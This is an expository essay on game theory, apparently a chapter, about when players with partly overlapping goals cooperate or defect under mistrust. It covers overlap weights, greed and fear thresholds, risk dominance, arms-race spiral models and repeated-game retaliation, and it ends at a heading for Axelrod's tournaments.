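# Cooperation and defection between agents with partly compatible goals when one expects the other to defect

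## Partly compatible goals and the games they produce

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. The choosers, called players, can be people, firms, governments or computer programs, as long as they have goals and choose their moves to serve them. In one standard problem, two players would both gain by working together, but each could do even better by leaving the burden to the other. A player cooperates by doing its part for the joint outcome and defects by taking an individual advantage that leaves the other worse off.

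Players have partly compatible goals when they want some of the same things and some different things. Two states may both want to avoid a war and both want the same province. Two business partners may both want the firm to survive, but each may want the larger share of it. When at least one player expects the other to defect, whether they can cooperate depends on how far their goals overlap, how likely each thinks the other is to cooperate, and whether they will meet again or can check up on each other. The overlap comes first because it determines which game they are playing, and mistrust works quite differently from one game to the next.

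### The prisoner's dilemma and its two neighbours

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy, persuaded two colleagues to play the same game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker soon added a story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) describes two bank robbers in separate cells, each of whom must decide whether to confess without knowing what the other will do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge.

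Staying silent is cooperating, and confessing is defecting. A player's payoff, where higher is better, is T (temptation) if it defects while the other cooperates, R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, and S (sucker) if it cooperates while the other defects.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S |
| Defect | T | P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Two sets of numbers will serve as running examples.

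| | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed-led example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fear-led example | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear is what it loses when a defector exploits it. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* stresses that both words stand for differences between payoffs, so neither describes a player's emotions.

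A player's best reply is the move that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's move. In the greed-led example, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, for 5 instead of 3. The best reply to a defector is also to defect, for 1 instead of 0. A move dominates when it is the better reply to everything the other player might do. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting dominates for both players, so here they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. The fear-led payoffs also lead to mutual defection, with 2 each instead of 3.

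As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for defecting requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Neither player needs to guess what the other will do, so expecting defection changes nothing in a single round of a true prisoner's dilemma, and a player who was certain the other would cooperate would still defect. Expectations matter only when greed or fear is absent.

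If greed remains but fear does not, then T > R > S > P. Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who steer at each other to see which one swerves. Each wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. Chicken has two equilibria in which the players choose their moves without randomizing, and in each of them one player defects while the other cooperates.

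If instead greed is absent but fear remains, so that R > T > P > S, the game is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The second name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to hunt the stag if he is sure his partner will too, and to take the hare if he doubts it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. In Rousseau's fable, the hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, so T equals P. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, also counts as stag hunts games in which the hare is worth a little more when the other player hunts the stag, as in the assurance games below.

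Changing a single payoff can turn one game into another. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) sets R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0, and varies T between 1 and 5. The game is a stag hunt when T is below 3 and a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 3. At T = 5, the payoffs are the same as in the greed-led example. Overlapping goals can affect which game a pair is playing in much the same way, even when the stakes don't change.

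### Giving the other side's payoff some weight

The simplest way to represent overlap between two players' goals is to add α times the other player's payoff to each player's own. The fraction α, called the overlap weight, ranges from 0, where a player is indifferent to the other's payoff, to 1, where it weighs both payoffs equally. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) builds a theory of cooperation on this formula and calls the motive an efficiency concern.

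Applied to the four outcomes, the formula gives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + αR | S + αT |
| Defect | T + αS | P + αP |

Take the column in which the other cooperates. Cooperating is the best reply when R + αR ≥ T + αS. Collecting the terms in α gives α(R − S) ≥ T − R, and so

α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

Now take the column in which the other defects. Cooperating is the best reply when S + αT ≥ P + αP, which rearranges to α(T − P) ≥ P − S, and so

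α ≥ (P − S) / (T − P).

We can call these the greed threshold and the fear threshold. A player who defects against a cooperator gains T − R and lowers the other's payoff by R − S, so the greed threshold is the defector's gain per unit of harm to the cooperator. A player who cooperates with a defector loses P − S and raises the other's payoff by T − P, so the fear threshold is the cooperator's loss per unit of benefit to the defector.

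In the greed-led example, a player who exploits a cooperator gains 2 and the victim loses 3, so the greed threshold is 2/3. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 and the defector gains 4, so the fear threshold is 1/4. In the fear-led example, the fear threshold is the higher of the two. A player who exploits a cooperator gains 1 and the victim loses 3, so the greed threshold is 1/3, while a player who cooperates with a defector loses 2 and the defector gains 2, so the fear threshold is 1.

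The greed threshold is higher than the fear threshold exactly when greed is larger than fear. If V is R − P, the value of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, then R − S equals V plus fear, and T − P equals V plus greed. The greed threshold is therefore greed/(V + fear), and the fear threshold is fear/(V + greed). Cross-multiplying to compare them gives the result.

Both thresholds are at most 1 in most games called prisoner's dilemmas, but not all. The greed threshold is at most 1 when 2R ≥ T + S, meaning that mutual cooperation yields at least as large a total as one-sided exploitation. The fear threshold is at most 1 when 2P ≤ T + S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both inequalities for other reasons, and notes that theorists sometimes include 2R ≥ T + S in the definition of the dilemma but never, as far as its author knows, 2P ≤ T + S. When the greed threshold exceeds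 1, a player stops wanting to exploit a cooperator only if it cares more about the other player than about itself.

### Chicken on one road, assurance on the other

The two thresholds usually differ, so in a middle range of α a player has passed one but not the other. What happens in that range depends on whether greed or fear is larger. The table gives full payoffs, which include the weighted payoff of the other side, for two players with the same α.

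| | α | Defect on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed-led | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Greed-led | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| Greed-led | 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 4 | Cooperating dominates |
| Fear-led | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Fear-led | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | Assurance game |
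| Fear-led | 0.8 | 4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | Assurance game |

As α rises in the greed-led example, it passes the fear threshold first, at 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, a player prefers to cooperate if the other defects and defect if the other cooperates, so the game is chicken. Above 2/3, the temptation to exploit a cooperator also disappears, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

In the fear-led example, the temptation to defect on a cooperator disappears first, at α = 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1, the player wants to match the other's choice, which makes it an assurance game. A player who gives the other's welfare 0.8 times the weight of its own still defects on a known defector. The player loses by cooperating with a defector until α = 1, where it weights both players' welfare equally, so any lesser degree of goodwill leaves the problem of trust in place in this example.

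Some games have no middle range. In the Encyclopedia's example, two people each own a cap and would prefer the other's. A player who hands over his cap loses its value V, whatever the other does, and gives the other kV, where k is greater than 1. Greed therefore equals fear, both thresholds equal 1/k, and the game passes directly from prisoner's dilemma to dominant cooperation. If each values the other's cap at twice his own, an α of one half is enough for cooperation. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reach a matching result by calculating the smallest fraction of the players' combined payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best joint outcome an equilibrium. For a two-player dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c to give the other player b, this fraction is c/(b − c), which is equivalent to α = c/b in the weights used here.

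Much of the work on this subject considers only the greed threshold. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. (Their numbers differ from the ones above because they apply the weights to the logarithms of the payoffs, to penalise lopsided outcomes.) They test whether a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. A pair can pass this test and still defect forever, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium in an assurance game. For two players who expect each other to defect, the fear threshold is more informative.

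Experiments with human subjects give the formula some support. Hashidate cites one by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), who held T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 while raising R from 3 to 4, 5 and 6. The cooperation rate rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. The greed threshold fell from 2 to 1, 1/2 and 1/5, while the fear threshold stayed at 1/5. The greed threshold starts as high as 2 because, at R = 3, mutual cooperation yields a total of 6 and exploitation a total of 8. The formula correctly predicts that cooperation rises, but so does almost any theory on which people respond to the gains from cooperation, so this is weak evidence for the overlap weight in particular.

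### Safe and unsafe powers

The greed threshold also separates two types of player. A safe power is a player that, with all its goals counted, prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, so its overlap weight α is above (T − R)/(R − S). An unsafe power prefers exploitation, and its α is below that threshold. The political scientist Andrew Kydd makes the same distinction in his work on trust between states. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes him as saying that a trustworthy side is willing to reciprocate cooperation, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it.

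The label describes what a player would do with a cooperating partner, not how it behaves in general or whether it means well. The label also depends on the stakes: a player with α = 0.5 is a safe power in the fear-led example, where it needs 1/3, but an unsafe one in the greed-led example, where it needs 2/3.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round only if neither player would gain by changing its own move. An unsafe power, by definition, would gain by defecting when the other side cooperates. So if even one side is unsafe, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, however generous the other side is and however much the two trust each other. A promise to cooperate does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

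What the pair does instead depends on the game. In the greed-led example, a safe power with α = 0.8 facing a wholly self-interested one has passed both thresholds, so it cooperates even with a known defector. The unsafe power takes 5 and leaves it with 0. The safe power does not regret cooperating, because it values the other's gain and so counts this result as 4, compared with 1.8 for mutual defection. A third party who cared about the safe power's own payoff might consider the result worse than mutual defection.

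With the same two players in the fear-led example, the unsafe power defects whatever the other does. The safe power would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, but it knows its rival will defect, and its best reply is to defect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this structure as a common-knowledge dilemma, in which only one player has a dominant reason to defect and the other defects because it can predict the first. Both end up with 2. An onlooker who saw only the two moves could not tell which player was which, and this is a good part of why it is hard to judge a rival by its conduct.

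Two unsafe powers can cooperate by luck. If both have α = 0.5 in the greed-led example, they are playing chicken, which also has an equilibrium in which each picks its move at random and cooperates with probability 2/3. Both will then cooperate in four rounds out of nine on average. But each would have defected had it known the other would cooperate, so mutual cooperation is not stable. Lasting cooperation between a safe and an unsafe power has to depend on something outside the single round, such as inspection or future dealings in which a betrayed partner can retaliate.

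### How much trust a safe power needs

Between two safe powers the obstacle is doubt, and the overlap model shows how much doubt cooperation can bear. Let q be the probability a player gives to the other's cooperating. If the other does cooperate, a player who has also cooperated is better off than if it had defected, by

A = α(R − S) − (T − R).

If the other defects, the player who cooperated is worse off than if it had defected, by

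B = (P − S) − α(T − P).

Cooperating is the better bet when q × A is at least (1 − q) × B. Solving for q gives the belief threshold, the lowest expectation at which a player should cooperate:

q* = B / (A + B).

In the fear-led example A is 3α − 1 and B is 2 − 2α, so q* simplifies to (2 − 2α)/(1 + α).

| α | Gain from cooperating if the other cooperates (A) | Loss from cooperating if the other defects (B) | q* |
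|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

A player with α = 0.4 is a safe power, but it should still defect unless it is about 86% sure the other player will cooperate. At α = 0.8, it should cooperate even with a partner it thinks more likely than not to betray it. An unsafe power should defect no matter how much it trusts the other player. At α = 0.2, for example, the formula gives a minimum probability of 1.33, which is impossible.

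If two players with α = 0.5 each see a 60% chance that the other will cooperate, both defect, because cooperating is the better choice only above 67%. They defect even though each wants to cooperate and thinks the other probably will. Each values mutual defection at 3 and mutual cooperation at 4.5.

With no information, a player might treat the other's two moves as equally likely. In the fear-led example, it should then defect whenever its α is below 0.6. Game theorists call mutual defection risk-dominant in that case, meaning that defecting is the safer bet, even though both players prefer the other equilibrium.

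Hashidate solves the same relation for the α that a player needs in order to cooperate at each level of expectation. In the fear-led example, the required α is (2 − q)/(2 + q), which falls from 1 when the player is sure of defection to 1/3 when it is sure of cooperation, so a player with more trust needs less goodwill. In the greed-led example, the required α rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as the player grows more confident that the other will cooperate, because defecting against a likely cooperator is more tempting. A player there with α = 0.5 does best to cooperate when q is below 2/3 and to defect when it is above. Expecting defection therefore makes it give way, as in chicken, whereas the same expectation in the fear-led example would make it defect. Advice on how to treat a mistrusted rival is of little use until one knows which of the two games the rival is in.

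When players are uncertain of each other's α, their expectations can be self-fulfilling. Hashidate works through a case with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −2, which are those of the fear-led example minus 2, a change that affects no decision. Each player knows its own α and believes the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/3 and 1. There are two symmetric equilibria. Everyone cooperates in one and defects in the other, in each case because they expect the other player to do the same, even though the payoff table and the players' goodwill are the same in both.

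The defecting equilibrium is more delicate in this case than the bare result suggests. If players expected even 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% would have an α high enough to do so; once they expected 14%, 20% would, and so on upwards. That happy drift depends on everyone's being at least on the edge of safe. With enough unsafe players about, distrust can spread instead. (An earlier proposition in the same paper assigns certain cooperation to players when the other's α is low and fear exceeds greed. It cannot describe best replies, since at α = 0 on both sides the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and defecting dominates.)

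### Where the overlap weight misleads

The formula describes a player who cares about the other, but goals can overlap without such concern. Two neighbouring towns may both want a clean river for their own benefit, even if neither wishes the other well. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, distinguish overlapping goals from concern for the other player. They define goals by what happens, such as a robot visiting the kitchen, and classify pairs of players by whether their rankings of outcomes are fully aligned, partially aligned or opposed. Separately, they call a player cooperative if it helps the other when it can do so without worsening its own outcome, and agnostic if it ignores the other's preferences, which it may do even when the two share all their goals.

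The difference matters for the earlier results because a shared outcome can produce a different game from the one mutual concern would produce. In the greed-led example with α at 0, if mutual cooperation brings about something each player values at 2.5 in its own right, R rises from 3 to 5.5, above T. The pair is then in an assurance game, which no amount of mutual concern would have produced from those payoffs. If instead joint defection causes a disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 2, P falls from 1 to −1, below S, and the game is chicken. Both the prize and the danger are overlaps in the players' goals, but a prize of this size makes two selfish players safe powers, while the danger leaves them unsafe. This is why the definition of a safe power includes the phrase "with all its goals counted" and does not mention α. To apply it, one adds up everything the player wants from each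 outcome and compares the total for mutual cooperation with the total for exploitation.

A single weight also assumes that a player can trade any outcome off against any other. Kulkarni and colleagues study players who cannot rank some pairs of outcomes, and for them no α exists. Their cooperative players can also cooperate in a way that the four payoffs leave out. When a player has several sure ways to reach its best reachable outcome, it can pick the one that suits the other side best without giving anything up. Some of the cooperation available between partly aligned players is presumably of this kind, and an account built on greed and fear will make them look more at odds than they are.

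Hashidate also restricts α to zero or more, which rules out spite. Rivals who want each other to do badly have a negative α, which makes both thresholds harder to meet. A real player's α is also unlikely to stay fixed. Someone who has just been betrayed may care less about the betrayer than before.

Finally, the two players' payoffs may be unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the plain prisoner's dilemma never requires comparing one player's payoffs with the other's, since each player compares only its own. The overlap weight does require this, because it adds the two players' payoffs together. When payoffs differ, the greed threshold becomes the exploiter's gain divided by the victim's loss. For example, if one player faces the greed-led payoffs and the other faces the same payoffs doubled, the player with the smaller stakes gains 2 by exploiting and the other loses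 6, so the first player counts as safe once its α passes 1/3. The player with the larger stakes gains 4 by exploiting and the other loses 3, for a threshold of 4/3. So even if they care about each other equally, each giving the other half the weight it gives itself, only the player with the smaller stakes is safe.

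## The case for defecting when you expect defection

A player who expects the other to defect can have good reason to defect too, even if it would much rather cooperate. In a true prisoner's dilemma, it should defect whatever it expects. In an assurance game, even a safe power should defect once q, the probability it assigns to the other cooperating, falls below its belief threshold q*. In the fear-led example with α = 0.5 for both players, q* is 0.67. A player who puts q at 0.4 expects 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.0 from cooperating and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 from defecting. Those payoffs already include its concern for the other player, so appealing to its goodwill cannot change the result.

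In Chicken, a player who expects defection does better to give way, so the case for defecting covers only prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games. It is more troubling in assurance games, where two players who both want to cooperate can each have good reason to defect.

### The safer bet

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the concept of risk dominance, which compares two equilibria by what a player loses if it alone departs from each. In the notation above, a player loses A by departing from mutual cooperation and B by departing from mutual defection. Mutual defection is risk-dominant when the product of the two players' Bs is larger than the product of their As. For identical players, this means that B is larger than A, or equivalently that q* is above one half.

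In the fear-led example, when both players have α = 0.5, each has A = 0.5 and B = 1, so mutual defection is risk-dominant. If one player instead has α = 0.8, its A is 1.4 and its B is 0.4. The product of the two As is then 0.7 and the product of the two Bs is 0.4, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant. However, the less generous player still has to be 67% sure that the other will cooperate before it cooperates.

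How much weight the concept deserves is a matter of dispute. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the equilibrium that is better for both. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk dominance the deciding criterion. Some models of large populations support his later view. Suppose that players with α = 0.5 meet at random, usually choose the best reply to what the population is doing, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperating pays only while at least two thirds of the others cooperate. If everyone is cooperating, mistakes by a little over a third of the players will tip the population into defecting, while the way back takes simultaneous mistakes by about two thirds. When mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time defecting. (Populations whose members imitate whoever is doing well, instead of working out a best reply, can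 settle on cooperation.)

Risk dominance ignores how much the players lose if both defect. Suppose each player's full payoff rises by 100 whenever the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation is now worth 104.5 to each and mutual defection is still worth 3, but A and B have not changed, because when the other cooperates, a player gets the extra 100 whichever move it makes. Defecting is still the safer choice for each player, but if both defect, each gets over 100 less than it would from mutual cooperation.

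### Hobbes, Schelling and the offensive realists

Thomas Hobbes gave the argument its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a government, people are so nearly equal in their power to kill one another that nobody can feel secure, and that the most reasonable protection is to subdue others before they become a danger. Because some people enjoy conquest, even those who would happily live within modest bounds must seek power or fail to survive. Hobbes also argued that where no authority can enforce an agreement, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so betrays himself to his enemy.

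In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958), an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, examined the idea that a small initial probability of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. He asked whether calculation alone could produce this kind of fear in two rational players who fully understood their predicament. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, quote his best-known illustration, in which a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and either thought is a reason to fire first.

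Offensive realists, international relations theorists whose best-known member is John Mearsheimer, see states in much the same position as Hobbes's individuals. No higher authority protects them, and no state can be certain of another's intentions. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) describes their view that these fears may prevent cooperation even between two states that want only security. When the stakes are high, a small risk of defection can be enough to rule out cooperation. If a state would lose 99 times as much by trusting a defector as by defecting on a cooperator, the belief threshold q* is 0.99, and a rival who is 98% likely to cooperate is still too dangerous to trust.

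Defensive realists such as Charles Glaser reply that two states seeking only security should have little trouble cooperating once they recognise each other as such, and that uncertainty by itself doesn't justify the pessimism. Andrew Kydd's 1997 model seems to support this view. In it, security-seeking states have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

### How a few aggressors can arm everyone

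Baliga and Sjöström showed that this result is reassuring only if states are sorted into a few distinct types. In their model, two players simultaneously decide whether to arm. Each has a private cost of arming, c, which includes money, moral reluctance and anything else the leader would have to give up. A player who arms against an unarmed rival gains a small amount, here 0.1, and a player who stays unarmed against an armed rival loses d.

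| | The rival stays unarmed | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 0 | −d |
| Arm | 0.1 − c | −c |

If p is the chance that the rival arms, arming yields 0.1(1 − p) − c on average and staying unarmed yields −pd. A player should therefore arm when

c ≤ 0.1(1 − p) + pd.

Suppose the costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A player with a cost below 0.1 is an unsafe power, meaning that it arms even if it is sure its rival won't. The other 90% are safe powers, whose preferred outcome is that nobody arms.

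If d is 1 and everyone knows that at least 10% of players will arm regardless, then p is at least 0.1 and the right-hand side of the rule is at least 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. Players with costs between 0.1 and 0.19 therefore arm too, purely as a precaution. Everyone can work that out as well, which raises p to at least 0.19 and the cut-off to at least 0.271. The players choose only once, so all of this reasoning happens before anyone moves.

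| Step of reasoning | Share arming, d = 1 | Share arming, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 27% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 65% | just under 20% |
| Limit | 100% | 20% |

With d = 1, a tenth of the remaining holdouts decide to arm at each step, and this continues until everyone arms. A player with a cost of 0.9 would stay unarmed if it saw even an 11% chance that its rival would stay unarmed too. If two such players knew each other's costs, staying unarmed would be the risk-dominant choice by a wide margin, but because they don't, both arm. Even if arming against an unarmed rival gains only 0.001, so that just one player in a thousand would arm regardless, arming still spreads to everyone, though more slowly.

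This supports Hobbes more strongly than the calculation of q* does, because the players assume at first only that a few others are aggressive. They come to expect defection by reasoning correctly from that assumption.

With d = 0.6, the cut-off becomes 0.1 + 0.5p, which equals p at 0.2, so the process ends with 20% of players armed. It ends there even if the starting assumption is that everyone will arm. Only players with costs below 0.6 would then want to arm, but if 60% were going to arm, only 40% would want to, then 30%, and so on down to 20%. Arming does not spread to everyone because the 40% of players with costs above 0.6 would stay unarmed even if they were certain that the other player would arm. For d below 1, the final share of armed players is 0.1/(1.1 − d), which rises steeply as d approaches 1, from 20% at 0.6 to 50% at 0.9.

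Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is greater than every player's cost, so the case with d = 0.6 falls outside their model and the case with d = 1 lies on its edge. In their model, everyone arms if d times the share of players with costs below c is at least c, for every c. They call this the multiplier condition. Evenly spread costs satisfy it, but it fails when low-cost players are scarce. If the share with costs below c is c² instead of c, and d is 1, then 1% of players would arm regardless of what they expect, and there is an equilibrium in which only about 1.2% arm. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, so such a pair could end up in either one.

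The spiral also requires distrust on both sides. With d = 1 and evenly spread costs, a publicly known cost as low as 0.19 creates an equilibrium in which that player and any safe rival stay unarmed. If the player's cost is secret, there is no such equilibrium, even when the cost is 0.9. The model therefore supports defecting when neither player knows the other's cost, but supports it much less once one player's cost is known.

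### Doubt about the game, and about one's own judgement

Acharya and Ramsay come closer still to the offensive realists, because in their model two states can each be certain that the other is trustworthy (in their sense, a safe power) and defect anyway. The states are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, or the defender, which puts them in an assurance game. In one version, one state observes the balance between attack and defence exactly and the other estimates it with a small margin of error.

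A state whose reading clearly shows a dilemma will defect. A state with a slightly better reading faces a one-in-two chance that the other's reading is lower than its own. If every state with a lower reading defects, the chance that the other cooperates is at most one half. When mutual defection is risk-dominant, q*, the chance of cooperation needed to make cooperating worthwhile, is above one half, so this state defects too. The same reasoning applies to each better reading in turn, so the only equilibrium is for both states to defect, however favourable their readings. Acharya and Ramsay add that other patterns of information lead to the same result without assuming risk dominance.

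I would not lean on this as a forecast, and its own arithmetic shows why.

When q* is two thirds, each step of the reasoning widens the range of readings at which a state defects by a third of the margin of error. A state whose reading is 30 margins of error away from the boundary would need about 90 steps to conclude that it should defect. Acharya and Ramsay intend the regress as a metaphor, not literally, for leaders' deep suspicions about how their counterparts see them.

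In Hashidate's fear-led case, the same payoffs allow both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium. Hashidate's September 2026 draft also considers another kind of doubt, in which a player has a best guess about the other's altruism but doesn't fully trust it. The player therefore considers more pessimistic guesses too, and gives them more weight the lower its confidence, measured by a parameter θ.

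In Hashidate's worked example, T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Under the player's best guess, there is a 64% chance that the other's altruism is above 0.43, Hashidate's threshold for a likely cooperator. That chance shrinks as θ falls, to 57% at θ = 20, 36% at θ = 5 and 1% at θ = 1. It drops below 50% when θ is about 10.3, and according to Hashidate, cooperation then breaks down even if the best guess was right.

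The example illustrates the idea poorly because greed is 5 and fear only 1, so by Hashidate's formula for the required altruism, pessimism should make cooperation easier. The result about doubt avoids this conclusion by using what Hashidate calls an approximation, which leaves out the other player's response. The idea makes better sense in a game where fear exceeds greed. A player with α = 0.5 who thinks cooperation is 75% likely should cooperate, but if it lowers that estimate to 60% to be cautious, it falls below its threshold of 67% and defects.

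### When the expectation misleads

All of these arguments depend on the player's expectation, which may be wrong. Suppose that a player with α = 0.5 in the fear-led example estimates q at 0.6 when it is actually 0.8. The player defects and averages 3.8, when it would have averaged 4.0 by cooperating. It might never notice such a small loss. But if both players make the same mistake, both defect, and each gets 3 instead of 4.5.

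Neither would learn much from the result, because each expected the other to defect and saw it happen. With d = 1 in the arms model, everyone correctly predicts that the rival will arm, even though nine in ten players would have stayed unarmed against an unarmed rival. A correct prediction that the rival will arm is therefore little evidence of what the rival wanted.

For the same reason, a rival's defection is weak evidence that it is an unsafe power. Before anyone moves, the chance that a rival is unsafe is 10%. With d = 1, safe and unsafe players all arm, so the chance is still 10% after a player sees the rival arm. With d = 0.6, 20% of players arm, half of them unsafe and half safe but frightened, so the chance rises to 50%. Arming would prove that a rival was unsafe only if safe powers never armed out of fear. Staying unarmed is much stronger evidence about a rival's type, since with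 d = 0.6 only safe powers do it.

A defender of the view can answer that motives don't matter in a single round, because an armed rival does the same damage whether it is frightened or greedy. That is correct as long as nothing can change what the two sides expect, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model, even free, non-binding talk can change it. Before choosing, each player announces "Hawk" or "Dove". Every player wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a motive to sound peaceful, but players with fairly low arming costs care most about matching the rival's move, and they do better to say "Hawk". If both say "Hawk", they recognise each other as willing to match and both stay unarmed. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. The most aggressive players say "Dove" and then arm. Ordinary players also say "Dove", but they stay unarmed if they hear "Dove" in return.

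Suppose that in Baliga and Sjöström's model costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss d is 1.5 and the gain from arming alone is 0.001. Without talk, everyone arms. With talk, there is an equilibrium in which about 4% of players are false doves, 2% are hawks and 94% are sincere doves. Neither side arms in about 88% of pairs, and one side arms alone in just under 8%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no form of costless talk can prevent arms races without some exploitation of this kind. They give Hitler as an example of a false dove. In 1935 Britain accepted a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one, and Hitler had no intention of keeping to it.

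Talk does not reliably prevent mutual defection. Another equilibrium always exists in which both sides ignore what they hear, and the one in which talk helps requires committed aggressors to be rare. Acharya and Ramsay also find that talk often changes nothing when states are uncertain about the military balance rather than about each other's private costs. If only one state can speak, and it has a finite set of messages to choose from, both still defect.

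Whether expecting defection sets off a spiral depends on the kind of conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, conclude that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first gives a large advantage. Otherwise, as in the game of chicken, expecting aggression makes a side more inclined to hold back, and a player who arms because it expects defection has misjudged its situation.

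Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argues that safeguards against surprise attacks are compatible with a national military policy, and that a country may improve its own military position by cooperating with potential enemies.

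## The case for conditional cooperation in repeated dealings

The arguments so far concern a single round. Rivals usually meet again, so each can base its next move on the other's last one, and defecting now can lead the other to defect later. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, made the best-known case that this prospect can keep self-interested players cooperating without goodwill or an authority above them. On his view, even an unsafe power will cooperate as long as the later rounds matter enough to it.

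### What a betrayal costs

The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, also called the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash described it in his comments on Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. A player that values the next round's payoff at 0.9 of this round's, and sees a 0.8 chance that the relationship will last that long, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

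Against permanent retaliation, a player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and so

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The minimum δ that sustains cooperation is 2/4 in the greed-led example and 1/2 in the fear-led one, so cooperation requires the same patience in both. In the greed-led example with δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 and defecting is worth 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. With δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

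Tit for tat is a milder threat. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who defects against it permanently gets T once and then P, as before. But a player can also defect once and then return to cooperating, which gains T − R now and loses R − S in the next round, when tit for tat defects in return. This is unprofitable only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 in the greed-led example and 1/3 in the fear-led one.

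The same fraction appeared earlier as the greed threshold for the overlap weight. Under tit for tat, a player who harms the other suffers that harm one round later, so even a purely self-interested player has to weigh the other's loss δ times as heavily as its own. Patience can therefore give a player the same reason to cooperate that goodwill gave in the single round.

However, tit for tat is flawed as a threat because retaliating can leave the victim worse off than forgiving. Suppose both players follow it and one defects once. If the victim retaliates, the two take turns defecting. In the greed-led example with δ = 0.8, the victim then averages about 2.8 per round, compared with 3 if it forgives the defection. Permanent retaliation avoids this problem between self-interested players, because once both are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone.

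### Axelrod's tournaments

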